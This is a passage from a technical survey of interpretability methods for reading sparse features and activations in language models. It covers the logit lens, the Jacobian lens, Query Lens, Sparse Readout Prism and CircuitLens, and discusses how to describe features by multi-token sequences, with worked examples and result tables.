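A feature can also be active partway through a word and help finish it. In "northeastern", the token after "n" and "ort" is "he", which looks like the pronoun. Since it has no leading space, a careful reader can tell it continues something, but the list doesn't show what.

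Tokens that contain only part of a word are common. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) classified the next tokens that GPT-J-6B predicted at 1,000 positions in ordinary text. It found that 14.5 percent were lower-case strings without a leading space, such as "itability" and "ension". "Itability" could finish "suitability" or "profitability", and "ension" could finish "suspension" or "dimension". A feature that promotes "ension" after "susp" may be doing something quite specific, but its list shows only the ending.

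### Tokens further ahead

The missing later positions matter only if a vector at one position affects what the model writes several tokens later. Pal and colleagues tested this in GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. They took the vector at the end of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and tried to recover from it the tokens the model would write next, here "New", "York" and "City".

They trained a linear map to predict a later token from the vector alone, either by first predicting the model's final vector or by predicting the output scores directly. They also transplanted the vector into a run of the model on an unrelated prompt and let the run continue. The prompt was either a generic phrase, such as a request to say more about something, or a sequence of ten vectors trained for the purpose. They tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

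| Method | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to output scores | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to final vector | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, generic prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The table gives the agreement with the model's own output for each method's best layer. The linear maps score lower than the transplants, but the two are not directly comparable, because the linear maps receive only the vector, while the transplants also receive the tokens in between. When tested on "York", for example, the model receives both the transplanted vector and the token "New". The generic prompt probably does better at greater distances because the model has received more of the true continuation by then. A baseline that used only counts of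 adjacent token pairs reached 20.1 percent for the second token, so the generic prompt's 20.8 percent is hardly evidence that the vector carries information about that token, though the trained prompt's 48.4 percent is.

The trained prompt recovered the second token best from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to recover from the last layer. In the transplants, the vector's information could reach the later positions only through attention, which the logit list omits.

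Information about later tokens seems to be present wherever the continuation is predictable, so these results don't show that the model stores upcoming phrases as units. The trained prompt recovered the second token 95 percent of the time when the model was at least 90 percent confident, compared with 26 percent when the model was less than 30 percent confident. For names of several tokens, the prompt's accuracy was 44, 42 and 37 percent for the second, third and fourth tokens, slightly lower than for text in general.

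Concept induction heads, which copy a whole word from earlier in the text, provide better evidence that models represent multi-token words as units. Feucht and colleagues scored each head by how much its output just before a name raises the probability of the name's second token, averaged over 1,024 names. The model predicts that token one position later, so the head's output must reach that position through attention. Projecting the output directly onto the vocabulary would show the first token at best.

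Heads with high scores are mostly in the early to middle layers, and few of them are also heads that copy single tokens. The two kinds also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the heads that copy tokens attend to the earlier "window", and the concept heads attend to "ane". Across all heads in this model, the score correlates at 0.44 with attention to the last tokens of names.

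Both experiments measured activations on given inputs. The results show that the model uses the omitted route for whole words. They don't show how much any one feature's decoder vector influences later tokens, because the vector at a position is a sum of many features' contributions.

### Wrong coordinates and wrong units

Reading an activation or a feature's decoder vector through the unembedding matrix is called the logit lens. It can go wrong in two independent ways, which are clear from how *LatentLens* (2026) describes such methods. A lens has a set of candidate descriptions, each with its own vector. It compares the internal vector with each candidate's vector and returns the highest-scoring candidates.

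The lens can make an error of coordinates, returning the wrong candidates because a middle layer represents "coffee" by a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix uses. It can also make an error of units, where the right answer isn't among the candidates. This happens when the vector represents "black coffee", because every candidate is a single token from the vocabulary.

Word fragments in a logit list can be noise even when they look like parts of words the feature promotes. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) shows a layer-1 feature whose logit list includes "anwhile", "theless" and "pie". The first two suggest that the feature promotes "meanwhile" and "nevertheless". But after the researchers corrected for the effects of later layers, the list contained "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", and they describe the feature as being about travel documentaries.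 The fragments were noise from reading the feature in the wrong coordinates, so adding whole words to the vocabulary would not have helped.

### Effects through later layers

Lee and colleagues make the correction by multiplying out what each later layer does to the feature's vector. Let $\mathbf{J}_A^k$ and $\mathbf{J}_M^k$ be the Jacobians of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $k$. The scores of their value variant, which describes a feature's output, are

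$$\mathbf{W_U}\left[\prod_{k>l}\left(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{J}_M^{k}\right)\left(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{J}_A^{k}\right)\right]\mathbf{f}_{dec}$$

With a single later layer, the product in the brackets is $\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{J}_A+\mathbf{J}_M+\mathbf{J}_M\mathbf{J}_A$. The terms are, in order, the direct route, the route through attention, the route through the MLP, and the route through attention and then the MLP. With four later layers there are $2^8 = 256$ terms, and the logit list uses only the direct route. Many of the other terms may be tiny, but a feature in an early layer has far more routes through later layers than one in a late layer, which fits the observation that logit lists are least readable in early layers.

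The invented four-token model from earlier illustrates the correction. Its feature has the decoder vector $(1, -1, 0)$ and the logit list "Tuesday", "the", "green", "Monday". Suppose a later MLP adds four units to the third dimension for each unit in the first. The feature's total effect is then $(1, -1, 4)$, and the scores are 8 for "green", 7 for "Tuesday", 5 for "the" and −1 for "Monday". The correction moves "green" from third place to first, but the list still has the same four entries, and no matrix between the decoder vector and $\mathbf{W_U}$ could add "Monday morning" to it.

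A second variant applies the same correction to the encoder vector and ranks tokens by how much they would increase the feature's activation if they replaced the current token. It therefore includes earlier layers that the de-embedding list leaves out, but each entry is still a change of one token.

Lee and colleagues report that Query Lens gives coherent lists for features with unreadable logit lists, in GPT-2 small and in small Gemma and Qwen models. But the Jacobians depend on the text used to compute them, so the list no longer comes from fixed weights alone. The formula also has no index for position, so it can't distinguish an effect on "black" from an effect on the "hole" that follows.

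### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes later positions and averages over many texts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't do so immediately. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_{final}^{(t')}}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{(\ell,t)}}\right]$$

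The average runs over starting positions, over all positions from there to the end of the text, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training data. On a single prompt, the Jacobian would mix the model's general tendency to express a concept with its particular use of that concept in that text. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency.

To read an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the researchers compute $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W_U}\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{J}_\ell\mathbf{x}))$, where norm is the model's usual rescaling. If $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. For a sparse feature, the corrected counterpart of the logit list is $\mathbf{W_U}\mathbf{J}_\ell\mathbf{f}_{dec}$. Computing $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ requires a body of text, but after that the corrected list is the same for every input.

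One of their examples shows how this helps in the middle of a word. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall", and applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", the meaningless continuation that a logit list would also show. In earlier layers it was "orange", sometimes followed closely by "lemon", although the model was not about to write either word.

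Another experiment shows that a fixed vector can have its effect much later. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the lens's vector for "lightning" to the user's part of the conversation. The model didn't write the word until the point in its answer where it named the thought. A logit list computed at the position of the injection would not show whether the vector made the word more likely immediately or only later.

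#### One row for each token

The rows of $\mathbf{W_U}\mathbf{J}_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors. $\mathbf{W_U}$ has one row per token, and multiplying it by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ changes the rows but not how many there are. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, while many important concepts take several tokens. The template lens and the concept lens are attempts to add entries for phrases.

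The average over future positions gives essentially the same weight to an effect on the next token as to an effect on the one after it. Even if "black" and "hole" both ranked high for the "black hole" feature, the list therefore wouldn't show which word comes first or whether the two belong together. A feature that promotes either word on its own could have the same list.

The other obstacle is that "hole" becomes likely only after the model has written "black". The lens measures derivatives on existing text, where the token after a randomly chosen position is almost never "black". If the feature promotes "hole" only after "black", nearly all the texts in the average contribute nothing. This is less of a problem for concepts like "lightning", because the model could mention them at many places in a text.

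The same researchers' work on concept vectors gives a rough measure of what single tokens leave out. They recorded the model's activations on requests to talk about various concepts and approximated each resulting vector with a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. Yet when they exchanged one concept for another, swapping this small part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5 percent. Single-token directions therefore matter a great deal for what the model can report. The remainder could contain representations of phrases, but also everything else the model computes about a concept without putting it into words.

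#### Early layers and small models

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens gives mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) favours the explanation that the lens fails to find what the model could put into words there, over the alternative that these layers contain nothing of the kind yet. Computing the Jacobian means working backwards from the last layer, so errors could accumulate before the calculation reaches the early layers. The proposed R-lens uses the same average but takes its rules for the backward calculation from relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output to its inputs. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching pairs of the two lenses for eight models. The R-lens may improve the coordinates in early layers, but it has the same rows as the J-lens, one per token.

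The J-lens is also not always better than the logit lens, which it is meant to correct. In one researcher's informal test, it was worse at recovering the model's own next token in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. It was worse at predicting each of the five tokens after that too, which is a more serious weakness because the method is designed to include later positions.

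The researcher used at most 150 texts to compute the lens, but this is unlikely to be the reason, since Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that their results didn't depend much on the number of texts. Other choices had a large effect. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average rank of the correct token from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still ranked that token far higher. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. And the J-lens wasn't designed for quite the same task as predicting the actual next words, as the "orange" in the middle of "crookedly" illustrates.

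Still, many of the transcoder features described so far come from GPT-2 small. For those features, there is no evidence yet that a J-lens list would be better than the ordinary logit list.

#### Dependence on the text

The list also depends on which text the J-lens is averaged over. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, computed one J-lens from English text and another from Chinese text, and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses had different top tokens on 64 to 100 percent of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses computed from different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 percent.

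The ordinary logit list doesn't depend on a corpus, because it is computed without any text. Anyone reporting a J-lens list for a feature would have to name the corpus along with the tokens, much as they would for a description based on activating examples.

A single average may also fail to describe a feature's effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026) found that few sparse autoencoder features push the model in one consistent direction across contexts. Features tied to static information, such as a factual attribute, more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions. Features for operations that depend on context had mostly diffuse effects. A feature for a name might belong to the first group, and an averaged list could then capture part of what it does. For features that depend on context, the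 average may not resemble the effect in any actual text.

### Chinese tokens in Qwen

The vocabulary limits what a lens can find even when the coordinates are good enough. Alibaba's Qwen models offer an unplanned test of this because their vocabulary includes single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思, roughly "what does this mean". The English equivalent takes several tokens.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that such tokens appear in J-lens lists for Qwen3.6-27B when the model reads ambiguous sentences, including English ones. In follow-up experiments, researchers gave the model the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and subtracted the lens's vectors for these tokens from its activations. The model recognized the pun without this intervention but praised the nutritional value of eggs with it. Subtracting the vectors of random tokens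 had little or no effect.

A second token, 大概率, means "most likely" and appears when a question has several possible answers. On five such questions, the model normally gave a single answer less than 12 percent of the time. When the researchers subtracted the vector for this token, the model gave a single answer much more often.

In a model whose vocabulary had only the separate English words, the lens could at best have shown "what", "mean" or "likely", and a reader would probably have overlooked them. Whether a concept appears in the list depends partly on whether the tokenizer merged the words for it into a single token. Qwen's training on Chinese text may also contribute by leading the model to represent these concepts in Chinese.

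The vectors are only approximations of whatever the model uses. Removing only the activations' component along them generally changed nothing, and the researchers had to subtract more to see an effect. An automated search for further tokens of this kind found fewer than they had hoped. They attribute this to the vocabulary, which is plausible, but the result would be the same if the model had few such concepts.

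### Splitting the output rows

He and colleagues take a different approach to the single-token list, breaking up the rows of $\mathbf{W_U}$ and leaving the internal vector unchanged. Each token has one row for all its uses. On the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" far above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B, but "bug" has the same row whether it means an insect or a fault in a program.

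Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves. It writes the row $\mathbf{w}_v$ of token $v$ as

$$\mathbf{w}_v = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{r}_v$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average row, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ are features that many tokens share, $z_{v,i}$ is how much of feature $i$ the row contains, and $\mathbf{r}_v$ is the remainder. Any score is a product with $\mathbf{w}_v$, so it splits into the same parts. In the example, "bug" leads "insect" by 20.37. The shared features account for 20.43 of this and the remainder for −0.06, and the largest contributions come from features related to software defects.

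To test this beyond individual examples, the team used the eight most informative features for each sense of a word to predict which sense a new text intended. For 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B, the predictions were 89.9 percent accurate, compared with 40.8 percent when the team shuffled the sense labels before choosing the features. The decomposition is less reliable for score differences in general. Across six models, it got the sign right and the size within 50 percent in 72 to 81 percent of cases, better than every simpler method they tried.

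The shared features also reduce dependence on the corpus's language. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese J-lenses disagreed on the top token for 51 percent of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75 percent. In one case, the top tokens were "London" and "伦敦", and the same feature contributed most to both.

He and colleagues applied the method to activations, but the algebra works equally well for a decoder vector:

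$$\mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{w}_v = \mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \sum_i z_{v,i}\left(\mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right) + \mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{r}_v$$

This could make some first fragments less ambiguous without running the model on the feature's inputs, though nobody has tested it. If the row for "black" contains one direction related to astronomy and another related to drinks, the "black hole" feature might raise the score of "black" mainly through the astronomy direction, and the "black coffee" feature mainly through the drinks direction.

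The method is less likely to help with fragments such as the "n" of "northeastern". The test of word senses included only single-token words, whose rows have a few distinct meanings to separate. The row for a fragment that begins hundreds of unrelated words may reflect little more than its spelling. Even for "black", the method could only indicate that the word relates to astronomy. The reader would still have to guess the second word, because "black hole" has no row of its own to split.

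## Describing a feature by token sequences

A sequence profile describes a feature by the ordered token sequences that activate it and those that it makes the model more likely to write. It can include "Neil Young" and "black hole" as entries, which a list of single tokens can't. It needs no new vocabulary, because every entry consists of existing tokens. Finding the right sequences is the hard part, since fixed weights don't rank sequences as directly as they rank single tokens.

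*N2G* (2023) and *Neuron to Graph* (2023) present an early method of this kind for describing neurons. It starts from passages that strongly activate a neuron, trims each one to the context needed to activate the neuron, adds altered versions, and stores the results in a tree. The first level contains the tokens on which the neuron fires, and the branches below contain the earlier tokens that must be present. For example, one neuron fires on "everyone" when "except" is in its context. An "ignore" marker in a branch stands for a position where any token will do, so an entry can contain gaps. The tree is easy to test because it can predict where the neuron will fire in new text, but it misses any pattern that occurs in neither the original passages nor the altered versions.

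### Reading earlier features in order

Researchers can trace which earlier features contribute to a sparse feature at each position, then read those features' de-embedding lists from left to right. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in their blind case study of feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a feature for semicolons in academic citations.

They searched 12,800 prompts and chose one of the 11 prompts on which the feature's activation exceeded 11. An algorithm then worked backwards from the activation at position 37. It computed how much every earlier feature and attention head contributed, kept the largest contributors, and repeated the calculation for each of them. The resulting chains led back to particular positions in the hidden text.

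| Position | Evidence from the lists | Actual text |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | opening brackets | ( |
| 32 | "P" | P |
| 33 | none reported | oe |
| 34 | "ck" | ck |
| 35 | surnames and parts of surnames | , |
| 36 | years such as 1973 and 1967 | 1969 |
| 37 | semicolons | ; |

Read in order, the lists nearly spell out "(Poeck, 1969;". But the feature doesn't depend on this particular name, and one prompt can't show which parts of the sequence matter, so the team traced a second. There, the year again came directly before the semicolon, but the opening bracket was eight positions before the semicolon instead of six. A profile with fixed spacing would miss one of the two prompts, so the entry needs a variable-length gap for the name. The year's contribution also came through a different attention head. Some lists for a much earlier position in the second prompt contained "Accessed", "Neuroscience"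 and "Springer", so the feature also seems to respond to signs of academic writing, which no short sequence would capture.

Small edits can show whether a token belongs in the profile. Many of the strongest examples had a comma before the year, but the tracing had never identified a feature for commas. Changing "(Leisman, 1976;" to "(Leisman 1976;" only lowered the activation from 12.48 to 12.13, so the comma hardly matters. With transcoders in place of all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 4.86 with the comma and 4.91 without it. The comma still made little difference, which is correct, but the transcoders reproduced less than half of the activation, so a trace through them may leave out much of what drives the feature.

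Dunefsky and colleagues counted five of their nine case studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was a feature for phrases like "said in an interview". Its token lists included "interview" at the current position, "in" shortly before it, and words such as "said" and "allegedly" earlier. In one failure, they had guessed from three prompts that the feature responded to the phrase "with a total estimated". Many of the strongest examples matched this guess, but the weaker ones often looked quite different.

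A separate list of tokens for each position also doesn't show which tokens belong together. This doesn't matter for citations, where any surname can appear with any year, but for a feature that responds to "social security" and "prime factors", the lists would also suggest that it responds to "social factors".

The labels in a traced sequence come from fixed weights, but the active features and the attention depend on the prompt, so the sequence is only a hypothesis about other inputs.

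### CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated part of this work in CircuitLens, a method for features that depend on context. For each feature, it samples 100 passages from a corpus of 24 million tokens, covering the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. In each passage, it computes how much every earlier token contributes to the feature through each attention head. It then masks every token except those whose contributions stand out and the one on which the feature fires. A second language model, the explainer, describes what the remaining fragments have in common.

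The masking helps with features like one in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which fires on various nouns and names with no clear pattern in their meanings. But the tokens that contribute through attention include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

A feature may respond to several unrelated patterns, so CircuitLens groups the passages before giving them to the explainer. It represents each passage by the set of earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the feature's activation, and by how far back each head attended. The similarity of two passages is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one passage has four contributors, another has five, and they share three, their similarity is $3/6 = 0.5$. The explainer describes each group separately and then combines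 the descriptions.

Features had an average of 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. These numbers depend on the clustering settings. One setting split the passages for a colour feature into a group for white clothes and another for green or black containers, while a looser setting put them all in one group.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens with MaxAct\*, which shows the explainer whole passages from a much larger corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. They tested CircuitLens on both corpora, again scoring the descriptions for clarity and purity.

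| Layer | Clarity: CircuitLens, small corpus | Clarity: CircuitLens, large corpus | Clarity: MaxAct\* | Purity: CircuitLens, small corpus | Purity: CircuitLens, large corpus | Purity: MaxAct\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
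| 25 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

With the large corpus, CircuitLens had higher clarity than MaxAct\* in all ten layers tested, but higher purity in only four. With the small corpus, it had higher clarity in four layers and lower purity in all ten. Isolating the relevant tokens therefore seems to produce more precise descriptions, but they still depend heavily on the corpus. CircuitLens also normally examines 100 passages per feature, while MaxAct\* uses 15, which may explain some of the gain.

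None of these scores separates multi-token units from other kinds of context, and the method may work less well for units than for loose patterns. The formula that selects which tokens to keep counts only what a head writes directly to the feature. Once an early MLP has assembled "Neil Young", a later feature can read the whole name from the vector at "Young". "Neil" then affects the feature through a head and the MLP, and its direct contribution may be too small to stand out, in which case the mask would leave only "Young". The grouping step does include earlier features, so one for the full name could still appear among the contributors, but the explainer wouldn't be given "Neil". The algorithm of Dunefsky and colleagues avoids this problem by continuing backwards through the earlier features.

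CircuitLens took 5 GPU-hours to record the activations for all layers, then about 8 GPU-hours to analyze the inputs of 1,000 features. At that rate, analyzing all the features in Gemma-2-2B's 26 transcoders, which have about 16,000 features each, would take roughly 3,400 GPU-hours.

### Measuring what a pair adds

Researchers can also choose a candidate sequence, run the model on it and record the feature's activation at the last token. They should include the sequence in the profile only if its tokens activate the feature more strongly together than each does alone, because the last token might produce a high activation by itself.

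For two tokens $u$ and $v$, let $a(u,v)$ be the feature's activation at $v$ when the model reads $u$ followed by $v$. Let $u'$ and $v'$ be unrelated replacements for the two tokens. The interaction score is

$$I(u,v) = a(u,v) - a(u',v) - a(u,v') + a(u',v')$$

It is the effect of $u$ when $v$ is present minus its effect when $v$ is absent. Replacing a token instead of deleting it keeps the other token in the same position. One would average over many replacements so that a single odd choice doesn't determine the result.

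The two invented features for "Neil Young" from earlier show that the score must be used with care. The first, with a bias of −1.0, needs both names to activate, while the second, with a bias of −0.5, needs only one. A third invented feature also has a bias of −0.5, but it receives nothing from the separate tokens and 1.5 from an earlier feature that detects the full name. The table gives each feature's total input, including the bias, with the activation in brackets.

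| Text | Adds both names, bias −1.0 | Adds both names, bias −0.5 | Reads the assembled name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Young | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.7 (0.7) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| another first name + Young | −0.4 (0) | 0.1 (0.1) | −0.5 (0) |
| Neil + another surname | −0.4 (0) | 0.1 (0.1) | −0.5 (0) |
| two other names | −1.0 (0) | −0.5 (0) | −0.5 (0) |
| Interaction score from activations | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Interaction score from total inputs | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

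The second feature scores higher than the first, even though only the first requires the full name. This is because the ReLU sets negative totals to zero, which makes the pair appear to add something even when the contributions simply add up. Computing the score from the total inputs instead gives zero for both features and a positive value only for the third, where an earlier layer has combined the names.

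The two versions measure different things. The score from total inputs shows whether the model combined the tokens before or on the way to the feature. To tell whether the feature fires only on the pair, one has to check the four activations, particularly whether the two in the middle rows are zero. A profile with only one number would not show this difference.

For longer sequences, one can replace each token in turn and take the smallest drop in activation. For "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", this drop will be large only if the feature depends on all four fragments. Reversing the token order is another useful control, because a feature that activates equally on "Neil Young" and "Young Neil" isn't specific to the name.

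### Too many pairs

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are $50{,}257^2$, or about 2.5 billion, ordered pairs. Trying all of them takes a lot of compute but is feasible. One run gives the activations of every feature, and the model can reuse its work on the first token for all 50,257 second tokens. The total is about 2.5 billion token positions, close to the size of the corpus that MaxAct\* needed for a larger model. But there are about 127 trillion sequences of three tokens, so an exhaustive search for longer units is infeasible.

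Even for pairs, the larger problem is noise. If a feature's scores were random and normally distributed, about 80,000 pairs would score more than four standard deviations above the mean, the threshold that WeightLens uses for single tokens in GPT-2. To reduce that number to about one, the threshold would have to be slightly over six standard deviations. Most pairs also never occur in real text, and a feature's response to them may have no bearing on how the model uses the feature.

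Fixed weights can narrow the search. The de-embedding list ranks candidates for the last token, and the corresponding list for an attention head ranks candidates for the earlier token. Combining the top 100 from each gives 10,000 pairs per head, or about 1.1 million pairs for the 108 heads that can write to a layer-8 feature, which is 0.04 percent of all pairs. In the first layer, fixed attention weights could also eliminate pairs that a head wouldn't connect.

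This shortcut fails for features that respond to words assembled from several tokens, because their encoder vectors needn't align with any of those tokens' embeddings. One solution would be to find sequences for early features first and pass them on to connected later features, as WeightLens does with single tokens. A layer-20 feature could then inherit "Neil Young" from an early feature, and the interaction score would show whether it responds to the name.

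A dictionary can also provide candidates. Running the tokenizer on a list of words, names and titles gives token sequences that are hard to find otherwise, including rare ones. The list should contain each entry with and without a leading space or capital letter, since these can change the tokens. It would still miss units that nobody thought to list, such as stock phrases and pieces of code.

#### Common sequences from a corpus

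The published work closest to such a search is *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025). The researchers ran the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens from a corpus through GPT-2 small and recorded which features responded in layer 8 of a public set of sparse autoencoders. Most features responded to at least one sequence. The researchers reported that the rest tended to have more interesting meanings, and suspected that these features depend on information from further back in the text.

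Common sequences are sensible candidates because an autoencoder can reduce its error most by reconstructing them accurately. Some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others in the training text. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs. However, they didn't subtract the effect of each token alone, so the second figure may include many features that depend only on the last token of the pair.

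Their measure of feature complexity comes closer to isolating the necessary sequence. They took the passage that activated a feature most, gave the model only the last token, and then added earlier tokens one at a time until the feature became active. They also recorded how many tokens it took to reach 90 percent of the maximum activation. For the "Neil Young" feature with a bias of −1.0, "Young" alone would not activate the feature but "Neil Young" would, so the required length would be two. This method finds a candidate sequence without searching billions of pairs, but it needs a passage that activates the feature, and it can't skip irrelevant tokens in the middle, such as those in the citation pattern.

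The researchers also trained autoencoders with a separate table that supplies a fixed vector for each current token, so that the features don't have to reconstruct it. Fewer than 5 percent of the features in these autoencoders activated on any single token. More features needed three or more tokens than in a comparable ordinary autoencoder, and one responded to the full names of famous people. These results may not carry over to transcoders, which have a different training objective.

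Recording which tokens occur together near a feature's activations is simpler still, but it may add little. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) represents each feature of a GPT-2 small autoencoder as a graph linking tokens that occur close together around its activations. Grouping features by these graphs revealed families, such as code-like templates, that grouping by decoder vectors missed. However, a baseline that used only token counts matched the expected families better overall. Tokens can also occur together near an activation without causing it, and the interaction score tests for this.

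### Scoring whole continuations

On the output side, a language model already assigns a probability to any sequence. By the chain rule, the log-probability of a continuation $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ after a text $x$ is

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

Running the model on a text where the feature is active and ranking continuations by this score would produce a ranking with two serious faults.

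One problem with ranking sequences by probability is a bias towards short ones. Every added token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so "black hole" can never score higher than "black". Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens introduces the opposite error. If "n" has a probability of 0.01 and the other tokens of "northeastern" follow with probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99, the whole word has a probability of 0.009, but the geometric mean per token is 0.31. "Northeastern" would then rank above a single-token word with a probability of 0.2, only because its last three tokens are easy to predict.

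The score also gives the feature credit for continuations that the model would have produced anyway. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", "New York City" is probable whether or not any particular feature is active. To isolate a feature's effect, one can run the model again without the feature's contribution, $z\,\mathbf{f}_{dec}$, and compare the probabilities:

$$R(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_{\text{with}}(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})}{P_{\text{without}}(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})}$$

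The following invented probabilities illustrate this for a feature that promotes "black hole".

| Continuation | Probability without feature | Probability with feature | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| of the | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| black | 0.020 | 0.060 | 1.10 |
| black hole | 0.020 × 0.10 = 0.002 | 0.060 × 0.40 = 0.024 | 2.48 |
| black coffee | 0.020 × 0.10 = 0.002 | 0.060 × 0.05 = 0.003 | 0.41 |

Among the two-word continuations, "of the" is the most probable when the feature is active, but the feature doesn't make it more likely. "Black hole" has the highest $R$. The comparison also removes most of the length bias, because a token that the feature doesn't affect adds zero to the sum. Of the 2.48 for "black hole", 1.10 comes from making "black" more likely and 1.39 from making "hole" more likely after "black" (the figures are rounded).

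If a feature promotes only the first token and the model completes the word without it, the later terms are all zero. "Northeastern" would then have the same $R$ as "n", as would every other word that begins with this token. These equal scores are correct because the feature doesn't select a particular word at the position where it is active.

A ratio can also be large when both probabilities are negligible. A continuation whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has an $R$ of 4.6, nearly twice that of "black hole". Multiplying $R$ by the probability with the feature active would rank such cases lower, but it would bring back some of the length bias, since "black" would score 0.066 and "black hole" 0.060. Setting a minimum probability avoids this, though the choice of minimum is arbitrary.

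In real models, the effect of one feature may be too small to measure well. To evaluate CircuitLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested how far changing a feature's activation shifts the output in the direction its description predicts. Average scores were at most 0.07 in every layer, both for their own descriptions and for the baselines. They think models are redundant enough to compensate when a single transcoder feature changes, and suggest intervening on groups of features instead.

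CircuitLens uses an approximation that takes less compute. It lets the model generate up to 15 tokens after the feature fires, then uses derivatives to estimate how much the feature contributed to each one. This is useful for features like one in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, which activates on tokens such as "on" and certain verbs but contributes mainly to phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Most features that affected the output influenced only the first generated token, although some in later layers influenced several. With the large corpus, adding this information to the descriptions changed clarity by at most 0.05 in any layer.

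Both the approximation and the comparison with and without the feature depend on the text. The same feature may promote "hole" in a passage on astronomy and have no effect in a recipe. Averaging over many texts gives a more general description, but it still depends on which texts are chosen.

### Words as ordered vectors

The Frame Representation Hypothesis describes a word's tokens by their fixed vectors, without running the model. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, represent each word by the unembedding rows of its tokens, in order:

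$$\mathbf{W} = \left(\mathbf{u}(w_1),\ \mathbf{u}(w_2),\ \dots,\ \mathbf{u}(w_n)\right)$$

A word made of several tokens can be represented by its token vectors, kept in order. This representation is called a frame, a mathematical term for a sequence of vectors in which none is a combination of the others. The order matters because the same tokens can form different words. In the Gemma 2 models, "ad" and "mit" form "admit", while "mit" and "ad" form "mitad", Spanish for "half". The two words have different frames, but averaging their token vectors would give the same result for both.

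To compare two words, the researchers match their tokens position by position. For frames with $k_1$ and $k_2$ vectors, the similarity is

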